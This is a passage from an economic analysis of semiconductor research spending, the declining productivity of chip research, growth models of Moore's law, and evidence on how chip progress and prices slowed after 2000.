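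It is also uncertain whether research spending nearly stopped growing in 2015. IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015* (2016) reports growth of 0.5%, to $56.4 billion, but gives the previous year's total as $54.1 billion, which would mean growth of about 4%. Growth rates over several years are more reliable than the rate for any single year.

### Research as a share of sales

Research grew faster than sales before 2000 because chip companies spent a rising share of their revenue on it. In IC Insights' figures, that share rose from 7–8% around 1980 to 10–12% in the early 1990s, and reached a record 17.5% in 2008 and 2009. Walden Rhines's figure of about 14% over more than thirty years is close to the long-run average, but the share varied.

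The rise in research intensity added about three percentage points a year to the growth of research between 1980 and 2008. It has added almost nothing since, because intensity was about the same in 2023 (17.7%) as in 2008. Chip companies can keep raising the share of sales they spend on research for a few decades, but not forever. Once that share stops rising, research can grow only as fast as sales. Rhines (2016) asked whether the industry had become so mature that companies would have to cut research to keep profits growing, but they have not cut total research.

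Research intensity changes from year to year mainly because sales do. In 2017 and 2018 a boom in memory chips raised the industry's sales by 21% and then 16%, while research spending grew by 6% and 7%. Intensity therefore fell to 13.5% and then 13.0%, as Semiconductor Digest reports. In 2019 memory sales fell by a third and total sales by 12%, but research spending fell by only 1%, so intensity rose to 14.6%, which IC Insights later revised to 15.1%. It was 13.1% in the boom of 2021. The 17.7% figure for 2023 is probably inflated for the same reason, since sales fell that year.

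The AI boom may be lowering research intensity again, because much of the new revenue goes to companies that spend a small share of it on research. Nvidia spent 10.8% of its revenue on research in 2024, compared with Intel's 33.6%. SK Hynix, a memory maker among the ten largest chip companies, spent 6.7% in 2025, according to Edaily. When sales move from Intel to Nvidia or SK Hynix, they therefore tend to fund less research, at least at first. But Nvidia's share is low because its revenue grew very fast, and its research budget still rose by 47% in 2024.

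### What the research totals leave out

IC Insights and TechInsights count research spending by companies that design chips, manufacture them or do both. They leave out equipment and materials suppliers, packaging and testing firms, universities, government laboratories and shared research institutes such as Imec in Belgium. Equipment makers are the most important omission, because much of the work behind a new process node happens at companies such as ASML. Chip factories bought $135.1 billion of equipment in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the trade association for the manufacturing supply chain. If equipment makers spent 15% of their sales on research, that would add about $20 billion.

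Cloud companies do not fit the definition either. Google, for example, designs TPUs mainly for its own data centres and is not a chip supplier. The published list of what the totals cover does not include such companies. If TechInsights leaves them out, it misses research on some of the chips that matter most for AI, and this gap has grown as more cloud companies have started to design their own chips.

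When a company makes many products, analysts have to decide how much of its research counts as chip research. TechInsights assigned $9.5 billion to Samsung for 2024. Samsung also makes phones and televisions, and the whole company spent 37.7 trillion won, or about $25 billion, on research in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung tops global chipmakers with nearly $59.2 bil. in investment* (2026). The difference of about $15 billion is about 15% of the industry's total in 2023.

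Some Chinese research spending may be missing as well. TechInsights estimated that Chinese companies spent $2 billion on research in 2023, about 2% of the world total. According to TrendForce, 238 listed Chinese chip companies spent 107.1 billion yuan (about $16 billion) two years later. Fast growth alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference, although the 238 companies may include kinds that TechInsights leaves out.

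Most of these omissions make the totals for research spending too low. They change the growth rate only if the missing spending grew at a different pace from the rest. Research spending by cloud companies and Chinese firms probably did grow faster, so growth after 2000, and especially after 2015, may have slowed less than the totals suggest. But the missing spending would have to be enormous to bring growth back to 20% a year.

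### Hutcheson's research crisis

In 2005, Hutcheson worried that research spending was growing too fast. He found that the combined research spending of chip companies and equipment makers was growing by 12% a year, about twice as fast as chip sales. He projected that from 2004 to 2020, research spending would grow by 12.2% a year and sales by 6.5%. At those rates, research spending would rise from about 17% of sales to 40%, which he called "clearly" unaffordable.

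Others were worried too. A SEMI-funded report from the same year estimated that the industry's research plans could exceed the available money by as much as $9.3 billion, according to a later account in Semiconductor Digest.

In a 2005 slide presentation, Hutcheson argued that the industry had to make research more efficient or let Moore's law slow down. He thought a slowdown would be dangerous because it would reduce growth in chip sales, which would force companies to slow their research spending again. He called this "a downward spiral that no one would want to initiate". The spiral is the virtuous cycle in reverse, and it makes up most of the argument about AI hardware, although the presentation does not mention AI.

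The crisis did not happen. Sales grew by only 4.7% a year from 2004 to 2020, more slowly than Hutcheson had assumed, which should have made research even less affordable. But chip companies spent only about 14 to 15% of their sales on research in 2020. That figure excludes equipment makers, which Hutcheson's projection included. Even if they spent another third as much, the total would be about 19%, less than half of what he projected.

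Twenty years later, Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, credited collaboration and consolidation. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion to develop much the same manufacturing process. If they all turn to one foundry that spends $2 billion on it, research spending falls by 80%, and the process may well be better. Something like this happened as the number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from about 25 to three. TSMC's research spending grew by 25% a year from 1998 to 2012, according to Semiconductor Digest's 2013 figures, as chip designers came to depend on it for manufacturing technology.

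This weakens the inference from slower growth in research spending to slower chip progress. When companies stop paying for duplicate work, useful research can grow faster than total spending. But the industry also partly took the other option, which Hutcheson had warned against, when Intel began releasing new nodes less often.

Hutcheson now thinks the problem has returned. The cost of developing a process to the point where the first product design is ready for the factory has been rising by close to 30% per node. He expects it to reach almost $10 billion for 7A, a future node named for seven ångströms (0.7 nanometres). Even if cost growth slows, he expects more than $8 billion, and that covers only logic chips, not memory. With so few manufacturers left, he sees little room for further consolidation, which leaves more collaboration or government subsidies.

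TSMC can probably afford this. Spread over five years, $10 billion is $2 billion a year, less than a third of the $6.4 billion TSMC spent on research in 2024. A competitor with fewer customers would find it much harder. The outlook also depends on sales. A 30% rise in cost with each node is about 14% a year if a new node arrives every two years, and about 9% if one arrives every three. Total chip sales grew 12.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, and growth at that rate would roughly keep up. If sales growth fell back to the 4% a year of the previous two decades, the cost of each new node would again take a growing share of the industry's sales.

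## Does chip progress need research spending to keep growing?

Each new process node costs more than the last, which suggests that a fixed research budget buys less progress over time. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years, but economists estimate that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. If the pattern continues, research effort has to keep growing for chips to keep improving at the same rate. But if research effort stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. In the standard growth model, chips would still be improving at more than half the old rate ten years later.

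### Eighteen times the research for the same pace

The estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study that also covers crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole. It starts from a simple piece of accounting:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

If progress is steady while effort rises, research productivity must be falling by the same factor.

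For the rate of progress, they took Moore's law at face value and assumed a constant 35% a year. This is a continuous rate, which compounds at every moment, so the number of transistors grows by a factor of 1.42 each year and doubles in two. (The rates of progress in the growth model below are also continuous.)

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper uses the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Research budgets also pay for machines and materials, but dividing by the wage is still the right test of whether a constant number of people can keep up a constant rate of progress. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave similar results.

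Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or 6.8% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The size of the rise depends on which research you count. Companies such as IBM and Samsung do a lot of research that has nothing to do with chips, and even Intel's research spread into other fields. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of the companies' research was on chips. About 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, compared with 8% in 2010.

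| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Only each firm's semiconductor share, judged by patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer chip firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates' chip research at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel's semiconductor share alone | 347-fold | 13.6% |

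The Intel figure mostly reflects Intel's growth from a tiny company that accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. But the main estimate has also changed a lot since a January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues, which put the rise at about 75-fold. The direction of the change and a range of roughly 8-fold to 26-fold are safer to rely on than the 18-fold figure.

### Which firms count?

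According to the science blog Nintil, the list of companies makes little sense. Intel outspends everyone else on it, so the results could reflect Intel getting worse at research rather than chips getting harder to improve. From 1996 to 2015, Intel's research spending grew 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, the speed of AMD's processors on a standard test rose about sixfold, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel's. The list also includes Broadcom and Analog Devices, which, according to the blog, have probably never made a chip that belongs on a Moore's law chart.

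But AMD no longer makes its own chips, so part of the research behind them happens at TSMC and the companies that supply its machines. Nintil redid the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers, which work on fitting more transistors into a given area rather than designing chips. Their spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. After adjusting for wages, effort rose about eightfold, and the blog concluded that the original result still held.

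An eightfold rise in twenty years is about 11% a year, faster than the main estimate for 1971 to 2014. That supports the claim that progress takes more and more research, but complicates the claim that research growth slowed. Chip companies' research spending grew by only about 5% a year from 2000 to 2018. Graduate pay in the data Nintil used rose by about 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2015, so the companies' research effort, adjusted for pay, probably grew by less than 2% a year.

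Neither figure is a good measure of all research on chip manufacturing. TSMC's research partly replaced work that other companies used to do in their own factories, so its growth overstates the growth of the total. The figure for chip companies leaves out equipment makers and includes a lot of design work that doesn't increase transistor density. The relevant research has probably grown by between 2% and 11% a year since 2000, a range too wide to show how much its growth slowed.

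### Could the fall in research productivity be an illusion?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, looked for assumptions that would eliminate the 18-fold rise in research effort. They began with the narrower estimate of an eightfold rise, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors. They then supposed that half of the remaining research went into other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors, which reduced the rise to fourfold. Finally, they eliminated the remaining rise by supposing that the best engineers had moved into software, so that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and produced a quarter as many ideas.

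The step from 18 to 8 comes from data on chip research, but the other two steps are guesses. Guzey and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the estimate was, and they themselves found it implausible that the true number had stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom, Jones and their co-authors asked whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally able researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005. That is hard to believe, given how much the industry had grown.

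Average ability may fall as more people go into research. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing research spending by wages already accounts for this, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort. This works only if pay closely follows ability. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) used earnings data to estimate how researchers' average ability changed as the number of researchers grew. They concluded that it fell substantially, and that a large part of the decline in research productivity was a temporary effect of the expansion. If the same is true of chips, research productivity would fall more slowly once the number of researchers stopped rising so fast, which would partly offset the slower growth in effort.

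Another dispute is about what "harder" means. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, Guzey and colleagues calculated, it rose about 64,000-fold, because chips now gain vastly more transistors every year than they did in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar complaint. After 25 doublings, it argues, nobody should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. (The figure of 25 comes from an early version of the study.)

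Forecasters of hardware progress can ignore this dispute. They need to know whether a constant amount of research can keep chips improving by a constant percentage, and Guzey and colleagues agree that the answer doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

### Is the number of transistors the right measure?

Nintil points out that transistor counts are the most favourable measure of chip progress, because they kept growing exponentially while other measures, such as the speed of a single processor core, slowed. Research productivity falls even faster if progress is measured by price-performance instead. Bloom and colleagues, who assume steady progress, similarly note that any slowdown in Moore's law would strengthen their finding that research productivity is falling.

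But transistor counts can also understate researchers' productivity. Chip companies increasingly worked on saving energy, which does not add transistors. Transistor counts also don't reflect the gains that AI accelerators get from using less precise numbers. Some of the apparent fall in research productivity may therefore come from research that improved chips in other ways.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a broader challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research than usual later got about 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 0.48% more. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, found that the effect of research on productivity also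 rose sharply, though research results seem to have become obsolete faster.

These findings are about patents across many industries, so they do not overturn the estimate for Moore's law. A chip company can file more patents per dollar while getting less density per dollar, if each patent contributes less. But the findings do cast doubt on the usual explanation for that estimate, which is that every discovery leaves fewer or harder ones to make. Fort and colleagues note that nobody has tied the decline in research productivity directly to the growing stock of ideas. Policy, regulation or market structure might be responsible instead, and which explanation is right affects the forecast for chips.

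### How progress responds when research slows

The usual explanation has a simple mathematical form. Let A be the level of chip technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and let S be research effort. The rate of progress g is the growth rate of A:

g = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

The constant α sets the overall scale. The other two parameters determine how research effort affects progress.

β describes how quickly progress gets harder as chips improve. With β = 0.2, doubling the number of transistors lowers research productivity by about 13%, so keeping up the same pace takes about 15% more effort after every doubling. This is low compared with other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy and at 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on whose research counts. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved so much, which required an enormous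 growth in research.

λ describes how well research can be divided among more people. With λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. With λ = 0.75 it gives only 68% more, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind across many studies. Bloom and colleagues mostly use λ = 1. They argue that duplication matters less when research grows gradually, and that economists do not agree on a better value. *GATE* uses the same kind of equation with its own values for both parameters.

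To see how progress changes over time, take logarithms:

ln g = ln α − β ln A + λ ln S

A grows at the rate g, and research effort grows at some rate s. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives (dg/dt)/g = λs − βg, or:

dg/dt = g(λs − βg)

Progress speeds up if λs is larger than βg, slows down if it is smaller, and is steady if the two are equal, when g = λs/β. Bloom and colleagues used the steady case to estimate β. Progress was steady at 35% a year while effort grew by about 7% a year, so with λ = 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2.

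Now suppose that progress starts at 35% a year and the growth of research effort suddenly falls. If the new steady rate is g* = λs/β and the starting rate is g₀, the rate of progress after t years is:

g(t) = g* / (1 + (g*/g₀ − 1) × e^(−λst))

If effort stops growing entirely, the formula becomes g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t). With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

| Years after the change | Effort still grows 7% a year | Growth falls to 3.5% | Effort stops growing |
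|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 35% | 27% | 21% |
| 20 | 35% | 23% | 15% |
| 30 | 35% | 21% | 11% |
| Eventually | 35% | 17.5% | 0% |

If growth in research effort halves, the rate of progress eventually halves too, but only gradually. A little less than half of the drop happens in the first ten years, and about two thirds within twenty. The drop is gradual because slower growth doesn't remove any of the researchers already at work, and because the remaining problems get harder more slowly as progress slows, which partly makes up for the missing growth. Even if effort stopped growing, the rate of progress would approach zero but never reach it.

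Small differences in the rate still compound. After twenty years, a chip has about 1,100 times as many transistors if research effort keeps growing by 7% a year, about 250 times as many if that growth rate halves, and about 80 times as many if effort stops growing.

The chip companies' own figures fall between the last two cases. If progress was 35% a year in 2000 and research effort then grew by 2% a year, the formula gives progress of 24% a year in 2010 and 20% in 2018. At 20% a year, the number of transistors doubles every three and a half years instead of every two. If effort grew by 11% a year, as it did at TSMC and the equipment makers, progress should have sped up.

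### How far to trust the formula

Changing the list of companies makes little difference to the worked example. A different list gives a different past growth rate for effort, and therefore a different β, but halving the growth of effort always halves the eventual rate of progress. The list affects only how quickly progress slows to that rate. After ten years, the rate is between 27% and 29% for all the industry-wide lists in the first table, and 23% for Intel alone.

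The same goes for λ. The historical data determine only the ratio of λ to β, which is 5 in the main estimate. If λ is 0.5, β has to be 0.1 to fit the data, and progress is at 30% after ten years instead of 27%. The eventual rate is still 17.5%.

The cause of falling research productivity makes a bigger difference. Guzey and colleagues suggest that large chip companies may have become old and bureaucratic. Suppose this, rather than the growing difficulty of the work, lowered research productivity by 7% a year and continues to do so. Then β is zero, and if the growth of effort halves, the rate of progress falls each year by 3.5% of its current value. It reaches 25% a year after ten years and 17% after twenty, and continues towards zero. The two explanations fit the past equally well, and their forecasts differ only modestly over the first decade but greatly in the long run.

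The formula also assumes that β stays constant. β would change near a physical limit, because another 1% of improvement would cost much more than it used to. A slowdown caused by physics could then look like one caused by a lack of money.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that slower growth in research could slow progress in the economy as a whole. They called the need for research to keep growing a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place, and thought it might help explain the weak productivity growth since about 2000. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, applied the idea to computing, arguing that the unsustainable growth of research effort "must surely play a large part" in the slower growth of computing power. This is close to the argument about AI hardware, but the post doesn't test it.

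### Does progress come from production instead?

The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright described in aircraft manufacturing: the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If production grows exponentially, that total doubles at regular intervals, so the cost falls by a constant percentage every year. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) therefore notes that Wright's law and Moore's law are not necessarily incompatible.

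According to Rhines, transistors have followed a learning curve since 1954, with the price per transistor falling by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. He expects the curve to hold after Moore's law ends, but he also expects prices to fall more slowly over time, because the total takes longer to double as it grows.

Gordon Moore's industry figures show how steep the curve was. The 300-million-fold growth in annual shipments amounts to about 28 doublings, and the average price fell 5-million-fold, or about 42% per doubling. (When production grows exponentially, the total ever made grows at the same rate as annual production.)

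Manufacturing experience can explain only part of this fall in price. Irwin and Klenow found a 20% decline per doubling within one generation of memory chips. At that rate, 28 doublings would have cut the price only about 500-fold, even if all of the experience had carried over to later generations. Research on new process nodes is the obvious candidate to explain the remaining factor of roughly 9,000.

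This is a general problem with learning curves. As *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains, a curve based on production alone credits production with all the gains from research. The two effects can be separated only if research budgets and production grow differently. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports a related criticism from the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in 2014 that estimates of learning are usually too high when they ignore progress that would have happened anyway.

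Cause and effect also run in both directions. Customers buy more transistors when prices fall, so price and production would be closely correlated even if manufacturers learned nothing from practice.

Still, if production drives progress, as Wright's law holds, progress should hardly have slowed after 2000, even though research spending grew much more slowly. Revenue from chip sales grew by about 5% a year from 1996 to 2016 while the average price of a transistor fell by about 36% a year, so the number of transistors sold must have grown by about 64% a year, not far below the 75% a year in Moore's period.

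The research model and Wright's law have more in common than this difference suggests. With λ = 1, the growth equation can be rearranged and integrated to give:

A^β = αβ × (all research effort so far)

With β = 0.2, the number of transistors on a chip is then proportional to the fifth power of cumulative research effort. This is also a learning curve, but based on cumulative research rather than cumulative production.

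### Or does progress simply follow the calendar?

Some forecasters predict costs without considering research or production. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled costs as a random walk with drift, in which a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock, part of which carries over into the next year. They tested the model on 53 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier data, and found that it predicted the size of its errors well.

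*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which bases forecasts on production, was only slightly more accurate than a trend over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), also ranked Wright's law first, with Moore's law "not far behind".

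In an online forum discussion about forecasting AI, one participant informally tested what best predicted transistor counts up to 2010, using plots generated by the AI model Claude. The calendar year fitted slightly better than cumulative investment, and both fitted clearly better than a measure of current revenue and investment. Assuming a three-year delay between investment and results made no important difference.

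The growth equation predicts that current investment should fit badly, because today's chips depend on all the research done so far. The bad fit therefore doesn't show that money matters little. The more relevant comparison is between cumulative investment and the year, and the difference in fit between them was small.

That contest is very hard to decide with this kind of data. Suppose that research effort has always grown by exactly 7% a year. The logarithms of yearly effort, cumulative effort and the number of transistors then all rise in straight lines. Each can be predicted perfectly from the others or from the date, so no statistical test can show which one causes the others. Only departures from steady growth can help to tell them apart, and before 2000 most of these were short booms and slumps. Small differences in fit may reflect little more than how smoothly each measure rises.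 Transistor counts rose smoothly, as did cumulative investment and, by definition, the date, while yearly revenue jumped up and down.

Another participant noticed that each doubling of cumulative investment had brought more doublings of transistor counts in later years than in earlier ones. Under the research model, that number should stay the same if β is constant and fall near a physical limit. It might have risen because better chips helped engineers design the next ones, or because some of the work has to happen in sequence and takes years whatever the budget. For example, researchers demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that now prints the finest circuits, in 1986, but chip companies did not use it in mass production until more than thirty years later.

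The participant who had made the comparison accepted that the trend would break if investment collapsed, but expected a straight line over time to work better for ordinary changes in investment. The other participant asked why a moderate fall would not at least bend the trend if a large fall would break it. Under the growth equation, a moderate fall does bend the trend, but so gradually that a straight line would give good forecasts for several years.

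Chip companies treated the doubling of density as a target and may have spent whatever it took to reach it, which could also explain why density grew steadily over time. In that case, research spending rose because the target required it. Slower sales growth would not slow progress as long as companies could still afford to meet the target, but progress could slow quickly once they could not.

Data from after 2000 should separate these views better, because chip companies' research spending grew much more slowly than before, while transistor shipments grew almost as fast. The forum participant who had compared the fits expected cumulative investment to fit the data after 2010 better than calendar time, but thought this would be misleading because investment had slowed in response to the end of Moore's law.

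## Did chips improve more slowly after 2000, and was money the reason?

If steady progress needs growing research, chips should have improved more slowly after 2000, when growth in chip companies' research spending fell. They did, but not all at once. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, processor prices began to fall much more slowly around 2009, and after 2014 new process nodes began to arrive behind schedule. Physical limits fit these dates better than a shortage of research money does, although money probably played some part in the later slowdown.

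### Clock speed

Until Dennard scaling failed around 2004, clock speeds kept rising, so existing software ran faster on each new node without changes. Clock speeds then stalled because higher speeds needed disproportionately more power and ordinary cooling could not remove the heat. For more than a decade, Intel sold almost nothing above 4 GHz (four billion steps a second), according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017). IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower.

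Processors kept improving because designers made them do more work in each step and put several processing units, called cores, on each chip. Flamm measured the improvement with test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer companies. The scores of Intel's desktop processors on single programs rose by about 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17 to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016.

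Extra cores help only with work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it less than five times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. But Flamm also found a slowdown in tests that run many copies of a program at once, which suit multiple cores well. Scores on these tests rose by 62 to 72% a year in the late 1990s and by about 25% a year after 2005.

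### Transistor density

Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area of silicon, kept improving quickly for longer. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and then about every two years until 2014. So new nodes began arriving faster at about the time growth in sales and research spending was slowing. Flamm partly credits the research consortium Sematech, which got chip companies and their suppliers to agree on a common timetable. But after 2014, Intel took about four years to reach its next node.

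Intel introduced new nodes more often, but its transistor density grew no faster because each node shrank transistors by less. In theory, a new node halves the area of a transistor. Intel's figures show a reduction of only 38% per node from 2002 to 2012, mainly because the wiring between transistors became more complex. That works out to 27% more transistors per unit of area each year, almost the same as the 26% from halving the area every three years. Flamm is a little suspicious of these figures because the reduction was identical at every node, which suggests a trend line more than measurements.

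Density has kept growing since then, but with more difficulty. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, engineers now save area by building transistors upwards, which requires new materials and more complex processing.

### Cost per transistor

Denser chips are cheaper only if the silicon itself does not become much more expensive to process:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of area × area per transistor

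For decades the processing cost rose only slowly. Each new node raised it, but every so often manufacturers moved to larger wafers (the silicon discs they make chips on), which lowered it again. If the processing cost stays constant, the cost per transistor falls by 21% a year when the area per transistor halves every three years, and by 29% a year when the area halves every two years.

The chip industry last moved to larger wafers around 2002. It expected to move again around 2012, from 300 mm to 450 mm, but never did. According to Intel's figures, processing a given area of silicon cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002.

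Intel has given its investors two conflicting histories of its cost per transistor, and only the first shows a slowdown. In 2012 it said the cost fell by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by 18% a year after 2007. In 2015 it said the cost fell by only 12 to 18% a year over the same nodes, then by 19% a year for the newest node. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical measure of density.

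Outside Intel, many people say transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm node in 2011. Constantin cites the consultancy International Business Strategies for this, and Stanford University shows transistor costs levelling off around 2012, using figures from a Qualcomm presentation. Google has repeated the claim, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Nvidia and AMD acted as if they believed it, skipping the 20 nm node and continuing to make graphics chips at 28 nm for five years.

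Whether newer transistors cost less probably depends on how many chips a company sells. To print a design, a factory needs a set of masks, which are patterned plates that work like stencils. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and $10 to $18 million at 14 nm, according to estimates Flamm cites. A $10 million set adds $2,000 to the cost of each wafer if it is spread over 5,000 wafers, but only $100 if it is spread over 100,000. Newer transistors could therefore cost more for a small designer, even though Intel found that they cost less.

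Wafer prices alone do not support the claim either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* cites an analyst's estimate that TSMC's prices rose a little more than threefold in ten years. At Intel's rate of 38% less area per transistor with each node, three nodes raise density about fourfold, which outweighs that rise. TSMC has introduced more than three nodes since 28 nm. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* adds that processors with over ten times as many transistors now sell for similar prices. If transistors had not become cheaper, the best desktop processors would cost several thousand dollars.

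The present is a more believable date for when transistors stop getting cheaper. The consultancy Simon-Kucher places the change at the new 2 nm node, where it expects TSMC to charge about $30,000 per wafer, up from $20,000 at 3 nm. At those prices, transistor density has to rise by 50% to keep the cost per transistor the same.

### Processor prices

Buyers care about performance more than transistor counts, so economists also track the price of a processor of constant quality. They can compare the price of the same model at different dates, or estimate statistically how much buyers pay for each feature and then follow the price of a fixed set of features. Flamm used the second method on two decades of Intel's price lists. The table compares his results with the official US price index.

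| Period | Yearly price fall, Flamm's index | Yearly price fall, official index |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 – October 2001 | 73% | 58% |
| October 2001 – February 2004 | 50% | 47% |
| February 2004 – January 2006 | 14% | 25% |
| January 2006 – January 2009 | 37% | 29% |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | 14% | 23% |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | 3% | 4% |

The late 1990s are a poor baseline, because processor prices fell exceptionally fast. They had fallen by 38% a year from 1975 to 1985 and by 27% a year from 1985 to 1994. In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) argued that falls of over 60% a year could not last, since even optimistic assumptions about technology implied no more than 50%. The rest probably came from temporary causes such as fiercer competition and weak demand. Compared with 1985–1994, the price decline was unusually slow in 2004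 and 2005, picked up again, and then slowed permanently around 2009.

In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Daniel Sichel dispute even that. They estimate that processor prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 8% in the official index. They think that in the mid-2000s Intel stopped cutting the list prices of older chips and gave large customers private discounts instead, which made list prices misleading for all but the newest models. They therefore based their index on new models only.

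Nobody outside Intel and its customers can see those discounts, so Flamm tested the idea on retail prices. If older chips had begun to sell at hidden discounts, shop prices should have diverged from list prices after 2006. Across 163 processor models from 2000 to 2010, the relationship between the two did not change. Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that the fast decline depends on using SPEC scores as the only measure of quality. When they added features such as the number of cores, prices fell much more slowly. In the published version of the study, *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), Flamm calls the fast decline most likely an artefact of leaving out such features. The retail test is indirect, since small buyers may pay different prices from Dell, but together the two checks make a real slowdown more likely than not.

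Price declines also slowed for memory chips, where private discounts from a single dominant seller are not a problem. In the Bank of Korea's export index, the price of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and rose slightly from 2011 to 2016.

### The cost of computation

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the cost of computing, regardless of the kind of chip used, to see whether slower progress in computing could explain slow productivity growth in rich countries since the mid-2000s. For CPUs, they linked three generations of SPEC tests using machines that had been tested on more than one generation. They then matched the scores to inflation-adjusted prices from hardware websites and estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each of three periods.

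For GPUs, they used price-performance data from the research group Epoch AI. They had no data on how much computing people do on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions. In one version, GPUs did 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year. In another it grew by 30% a year, and in a third it followed the share of GPUs in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

Their tables give the rates as base-10 logarithms, which look smaller than the real declines. Converted to ordinary percentages, the cost of a given amount of computing fell each year by:

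| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four tests | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |
| Both, GPU share growing 10% a year | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| Both, GPU share as in supercomputers | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| Both, GPU share growing 30% a year | 36% | 19% | 17% |

In the table, the yearly decline in the cost of computing on CPUs roughly halved after 2005, and Coyle and Hampton report that the change was statistically significant in three of the four tests. This does not really support their conclusion that the cost of computing kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s and slowed only then. The conclusion fits performance better than cost, since scores for running many tasks at once improved at about the old rate until 2015. From 2000 to 2022, computing on CPUs became about 100 times cheaper. In an older series by William Nordhaus,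 which covers whole computers and so is only roughly comparable, computing became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1990 and 2010.

The study also cannot date the slowdown exactly, because Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the dividing years instead of estimating them. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates the slowdown to 2010. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) mentions both a slight slowdown around 2010 and one since 2015.

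The 3% figure for recent CPUs is also unreliable. It averages falls of about 10% a year in the tests that run many tasks at once with a rise of 15% a year in one test of single tasks. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses may have pushed up the price of chips that do well on that test, and pandemic shortages may have added to the rise. Most of the SPEC scores come from servers, so they are a poor guide to phones or home computers.

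For AI, the most important assumption is how fast GPUs' share of computing grew. If it grew quickly, the overall cost of computing fell almost as fast after 2015 as in the ten years before. Much of the later slowdown therefore affected CPUs, which do little of the arithmetic in AI training. The slowdown also looks milder in an index that David Byrne and two co-authors built from transistor counts. According to Coyle and Hampton, the index shows that chip output grew less dramatically in the 1990s than official figures suggest and slowed less from the late 2000s.

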